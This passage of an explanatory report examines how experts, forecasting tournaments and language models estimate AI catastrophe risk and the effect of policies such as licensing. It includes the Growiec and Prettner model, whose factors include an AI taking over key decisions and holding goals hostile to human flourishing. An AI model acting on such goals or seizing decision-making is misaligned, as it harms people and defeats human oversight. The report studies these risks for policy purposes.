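| Measure | Speed | Racing | Misuse | Safety work | Group estimate for a channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
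| Licensing | Slower | Less at home, perhaps more abroad | Less | More | None known |
| Compute reporting | Little change | Less, if it builds trust | Little change | Little change | None known, beyond a workshop's view that it would barely change the number of frontier developers |
| Pause | Slower | Either way | Less while it lasts | More time, but no new models to study | Racing only: the workshop expected a training cap to increase the number of frontier developers |
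| Evaluation mandates | Slightly slower | Less, if all rivals must test | Less | More | None known |
| Open-weight restrictions | Slightly slower | Fewer competitors | Less | Either way, since outside researchers lose access | Misuse only, in the biorisk study's package of safeguards |

Wave 9 links rapid AI progress to the risk, but no panel seems to have been asked how much any of the five measures would change the chance of rapid progress. The fall from 30% to 10% in the example is invented because there is no survey result to use instead. Workshop participants estimated only how policy would affect racing, not how racing affects the risk. The biorisk study collected direct estimates of the risk from misuse.

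A survey could ask the missing question about licensing and catastrophe in the same way that Karger and colleagues asked about economic policies. Their respondents estimated how six policies would affect growth and the share of people in the labour force, once with no assumption about AI and once assuming rapid AI progress.

### Four factors of doom

Another way to split the risk is into events that must happen one after another. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider transformative AI, which they define as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people. Their model has four probabilities:

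- *p₁*: transformative AI arrives within a chosen period
- *p₂*: it then takes over the most important decisions
- *p₃*: its goals conflict with human flourishing
- *p₄*: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change

Each assumes that the events needed to reach that point have happened. The probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is

**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

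If all four probabilities are 50%, an AI with bad goals from the start contributes 12.5%, and one whose goals go wrong later contributes 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk from AI should be higher.

The four factors correspond loosely to different policies. A long pause would lower *p₁*, rules that keep humans in charge of important decisions would lower *p₂*, and safety research would lower *p₃* and *p₄*. If all four start at 50%, halving *p₁* or *p₂* alone removes 9.4 percentage points of risk, but halving both removes only 14.1, because the policies partly prevent the same disasters. The two kinds of safety research reinforce each other. Halving *p₃* or *p₄* alone removes 3.1 points, while halving both removes 7.8, because giving an AI good goals helps more if they will stay good.

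Two people with nearly the same p(doom) can therefore expect different benefits from a policy. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, transformative AI is certain to arrive, *p₂* and *p₃* are 30%, and *p₄* is 50%, which again gives a p(doom) of about 20%. A rule that lowered the chance of a takeover by 10 percentage points would reduce p(doom) by 6.5 points in this case, but by 3.8 points if all four factors started at 50%.

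Growiec and Prettner matched several such sets of numbers to the published estimates of well-known people, but they stress that they chose the numbers themselves. To their knowledge, no one had elicited expert estimates of the four factors. LEAP's Wave 8 included a question fairly close to *p₁*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. But the definition covered only non-physical work, so it was easier to meet than that of transformative AI. Carlsmith and Greenblatt have each multiplied a chain of probabilities, but these were personal estimates, and their steps differed from the four factors.

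### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Researchers call this kind of splitting *decomposition* and have tested it on quantities whose true values they could look up. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated parts of it, which the researchers multiplied together. The table shows typical errors for five of the ten quantities.

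| Quantity | Direct estimates were off by a factor of | Estimates from parts were off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US each year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 4.9 | 47 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, often enormously, but made them worse for three of the four smaller quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition is useful when people are very unsure of an extreme number, and risky otherwise. They also say the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole, and errors in the parts should not all go in the same direction.

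The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, but only some people's estimates of it are extreme. MacGregor and Armstrong give the one-in-100-million chance of dying from botulism as an example of an extremely small number, though they tested only large numbers. By their reasoning, decomposition might be more helpful to a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% than to someone who puts it at 20%.

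The parts are probably no easier to estimate than the whole. Karger and colleagues found that economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but that the range of outcomes they considered plausible widened under rapid progress. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend asking directly about the whole when those answers agree more closely than answers about the parts. They intended the rule for parts that are multiplied together, and forecasts of growth may be a poor guide to forecasts of catastrophe. Still, the danger in a world full of superhuman machines seems no easier to estimate than the danger overall.

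Multiplication makes shared errors worse. Two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, also warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Someone with a gloomy view of AI is likely to overestimate every factor. If all four of Growiec and Prettner's factors are really 50% and she puts each at 60%, her final estimate will be 30% instead of 19%.

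Splitting a forecast into many steps can make the overall probability too low. If eight steps each have a 95% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 66%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets 27%, though no single answer looks far off. She may also forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if powerful AI has arrived and nobody has made it safe, companies in that world may well deploy it recklessly.

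Omitting a path to disaster also makes the estimated risk too low. Without the possibility that good goals go wrong later, Growiec and Prettner's total would be 12.5% instead of 19%, a third lower.

Adding up the probabilities of overlapping risks can make the total too high. For example, the probabilities that Saeri and colleagues' panel gave to 24 such risks add up to more than 120%, even with mitigation.

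Researchers must also choose how many scenarios to use. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how that number affects the precision of the combined forecast. Using only two scenarios for the speed of AI leaves out the middle, where the panel placed about half the weight. With ten, respondents would have to imagine small differences between worlds nobody has seen. Researchers have not yet agreed on a method for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents an agenda of open questions, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts and five research traditions.

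A survey could ask experts to estimate the change in risk both directly and channel by channel. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods generally settled on a figure between the two results. If an expert says directly that licensing would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, but her answers about the channels imply 0.5, she has probably made a mistake. Researchers could show her both figures and ask which of her answers she wants to change.

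## Can anyone check whether these estimates are right?

An expert can make her direct estimate of a law's effect consistent with her answers about the channels, but both can still be wrong. People normally check a forecast by waiting to see what happens. This doesn't work for a risk shift, which is the difference in risk between a world with the law and a world without it, because only one of those worlds will ever exist.

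Researchers can estimate the effects of many laws by comparing places, such as similar roads with and without a speed limit. But an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would probably hit countries whether or not they had passed a law to prevent it, so comparing those countries would be a poor way to estimate the law's effect.

Even the outcome we can observe is weak evidence about which estimate is right. Suppose one forecaster thinks licensing would lower the risk of catastrophe this century from 20% to 10%, and another thinks it would stay at 20%. A legislature passes the law, and the century ends without a catastrophe. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 80%. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should now think there is a 53% chance that the first was right. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come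 too late to be useful, and no one could check the forecasts if humanity went extinct.

Researchers can still check the same people's near-term forecasts and the intermediate outcomes that might lead to a disaster. They can also check whether each person's answers are consistent and whether different groups agree.

### Two surprises in biology

Most participants in the biorisk study predicted that an AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

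This result also gave a rare chance to check a conditional forecast. The experts had put the risk of a deadly epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached the virology threshold. Once AI reached it, estimates should have risen about fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed another panel later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, though for a slightly broader kind of disaster. The two panels may have differed, or the first may have pictured a much more capable AI than the one that passed the test. Or people may overestimate how much a development would change their minds. If so, experts who try to imagine the effect of a law may make the same mistake.

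Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on the wet-lab trial. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete the three laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to also use language models, including some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The table compares the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

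| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about the same size, the results correspond to roughly five successes without language models and four with them. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians.

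AI learned to answer troubleshooting questions sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than forecasters expected. So the forecasters' risk estimates can't be corrected simply by raising or lowering them all.

The trial changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly compared with the range of opinion on the panel. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

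### Scoring the 2023 workshop

Several forecasts from the AI Pathways workshop have now come due. The table compares Metaculus's published medians with what happened.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The United States requires reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes in 2024, but revoked in January 2025 |
| The open-source ecosystem produces an equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes |
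| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| The United States restricts training compute by 2025 | 30% if a moderate AI disaster happened first, 10% if not | No |

The reporting forecast is hard to score. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The White House announced in January 2024 that the requirement was in force, and President Trump revoked the order a year later. The forecast came true if the requirement only had to exist at some point before 2026, but not if it still had to be in force at the deadline, and Metaculus's short description fits either reading.

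Open models caught up with GPT-4 well before the deadline. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, performed about as well as the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks. By October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had launched a model that outscored GPT-6 Astra on one index, and the company had promised to publish the model's weights, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). In the September 2024 presidential debate, Kamala Harris mentioned AI only in passing, and Donald Trump didn't take it up.

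A common way to grade forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the three unconditional forecasts in the table, the workshop averages about 0.40 if the ambiguous question, on the reporting requirement, counts as a yes and about 0.16 if it counts as a no. Three questions would be too few even without that ambiguity, since it takes about 100 to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The forecasting proficiency test*.

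Three more forecasts expire at the end of 2026. They concern limits on training compute (15%), API restrictions (7%) and a joint statement by three of the largest AI companies committing to constrain development or deployment (50%).

Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. One of the two compute forecasts assumes a moderate disaster before 2025 and the other assumes none, so only one can ever be scored, and nobody can score the difference between them. The same is true of the workshop's estimates of recursive self-improvement with and without API restrictions. If the United States never imposes the restrictions, nobody can test the estimate that assumes them.

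### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a longer track record. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

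Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, and their record on short-run questions does not show that this is too low. They came closer than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so selecting the best short-run forecasters would not favour either high or low estimates of risk.

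Individual experts and superforecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also predict that no catastrophe will ever occur, and that prediction would seem very accurate until a catastrophe happened.

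The next questions are due to be answered in 2030, and researchers are trying to find better ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Conditional Trees* that questions developed with experts and due in 2030 were nine times as informative about extinction risk as popular questions on forecasting platforms. They measured how informative a question was by how much forecasters expected its answer to change their estimates of that risk. The virology test suggests that such expectations can be wrong.

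### Consistency and agreement

Consistency checks like those in the nuclear study can reveal mistakes before the outcome is known. But passing them does little to show that the estimates are right, since someone who answers 0% to every question about AI catastrophe, with or without a law, would also pass.

Large disagreements also show that some estimates are wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate is 167 times the sceptics'. Whatever the right figure is, at least one of these medians is off by a factor of about 13 (the square root of 167) or more.

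Agreement is weaker evidence, since people can share a mistake. AI models are the clearest example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The models' agreement doesn't make 10% more likely to be right, because they probably trained on much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of cases.

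### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these checks is good enough. They note that scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any they have seen, because thousands of small impacts are on record and physics links an asteroid's energy to the damage it would do. They say AI has no such record or theory.

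They argue that a good track record on other questions, such as elections, is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They add that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict events of every probability. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to make roughly 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

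This calculation overstates the difficulty because it averages over all events, and the two forecasters disagree on only 1% of them. A researcher could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. Their true probability averages 0.5%, so out of 2,000 such events, the forecaster would expect 20 to happen, but only about ten would. If her forecasts were right, so few would happen only about one time in 100. The error would be even easier to detect if she gave 1% to one-in-a-million events, since she would expect five out of 500 to happen and almost certainly none would. However, passing this test on ordinary rare events wouldn't show that a forecaster could judge the risk of extinction from AI, so the objection about track records still holds.

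Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens. This bias would affect absolute reductions more than relative ones. If a forecaster doubles her estimate of the risk both with and without a law, the reduction in percentage points also doubles, but the relative reduction stays the same.

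Their main objection is that governments shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

A government that ignores these forecasts still makes a judgement about probability when it decides whether a law is worth its cost. Suppose it rejects a law that would cost $8 billion. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the government values each life at $1 million, preventing that catastrophe is worth $800 trillion. Rejecting the law because of its cost then makes sense only if the law would lower the risk by less than 0.001 percentage points. An official who rejects it for that reason, while saying that nobody knows its effect, is still acting as if the effect were smaller than that. This doesn't make anyone's estimate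 more reliable, and a government could still reject the law on grounds of liberty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay objects that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident in that claim either. The commenter also asks why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not have to help if it is high.

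Another reader points out that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, but AI exists only because people build it. There is also no natural baseline without precautions, because companies make AI controllable in order to sell it. This is a serious problem for a single estimate of the risk from AI. It matters less for a risk shift, because the question can define the comparison world as one where companies take the precautions they would take without the law.

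In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes a similar exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have less data to work with, though, because terrorist attacks have a much longer history than AI disasters.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

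Forecasters have less reason to work hard on a question if nobody will ever know the answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong track records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to study the question carefully, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

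The method could fail if everyone expected everyone else to be lazy, since they could all write zero and collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that even one forecaster known to be conscientious can prevent this, because the others then have to try to match her. A forecaster might also ignore evidence that she thinks nobody else has found. But if each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

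In one test, 1,284 people recruited online predicted things such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. The researchers randomly offered them prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lot. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel, which could win prizes for being right about real events. In a study of AI catastrophe, both groups would be trying to predict each other's estimates, and neither could win anything for being right.

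Karger and colleagues then used the method to evaluate real policies. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies or packages would affect American deaths from COVID-19. They assumed each policy would take effect immediately, so they wouldn't treat its adoption as a sign of a worsening epidemic. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

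Like the forecasters, later researchers found that bans on large gatherings and contact tracing did relatively little, but they found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy. The forecasters also did badly on a baseline question with a known answer. Their combined median for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual number had reached about 317,000 by late September. So two teams can agree closely about policies and still badly misjudge the danger those policies are meant to reduce.

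The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who were worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The better predictors may have understood opposing arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would tend to predict other people's answers badly, whether or not that estimate was right.

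Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the tournament's medians are now public, so forecasters paid for matching one another can start from those figures. Their answers would then converge without anyone having learned more about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are more hopeful, arguing in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts for the next one to five years could save a huge number of lives in expectation.

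### Forecasts from language models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Each week, the models search the web and estimate the probability of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the median estimate for each. At launch, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's expert panel had given lower estimates on a similar question a few months earlier.

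The dashboard's conditional forecasts cover AI capabilities but not yet policies. Each model predicts the highest score any AI will have on a capabilities index in six months, then estimates the risks if the score turns out higher or lower than expected. The white paper published with the dashboard adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios.

Automated forecasts could solve some problems with surveys of people. Models don't get tired, so researchers could ask about hundreds of laws and change one clause at a time. Separate copies of a model could estimate the risk with and without a law, so that neither answer influenced the other. Researchers would have to repeat each question, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In the survey of 241 models, averaging five runs made the estimates considerably more reliable.

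The main reason to trust these forecasts is that the best model has matched superforecasters on the institute's accuracy benchmark. But the benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it can't test forecasts of extinction or of what would have happened without a law. The four models also come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and can look up the experts' published estimates. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

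Neither reciprocal scoring nor AIRO can show how much a law would change the risk. Even if two groups of forecasters and four AI models all concluded that licensing would lower it by 2 percentage points, their estimates would have been compared only with other judgements.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving automated forecasters access to AI companies' code and research notes. The forecasters would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within one to 12 months if a company released a model, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. Some of these forecasts could be checked because they cover such short periods. But if regulators blocked every release that the forecasters considered dangerous, only the forecasts for releases that had seemed safe could be checked.
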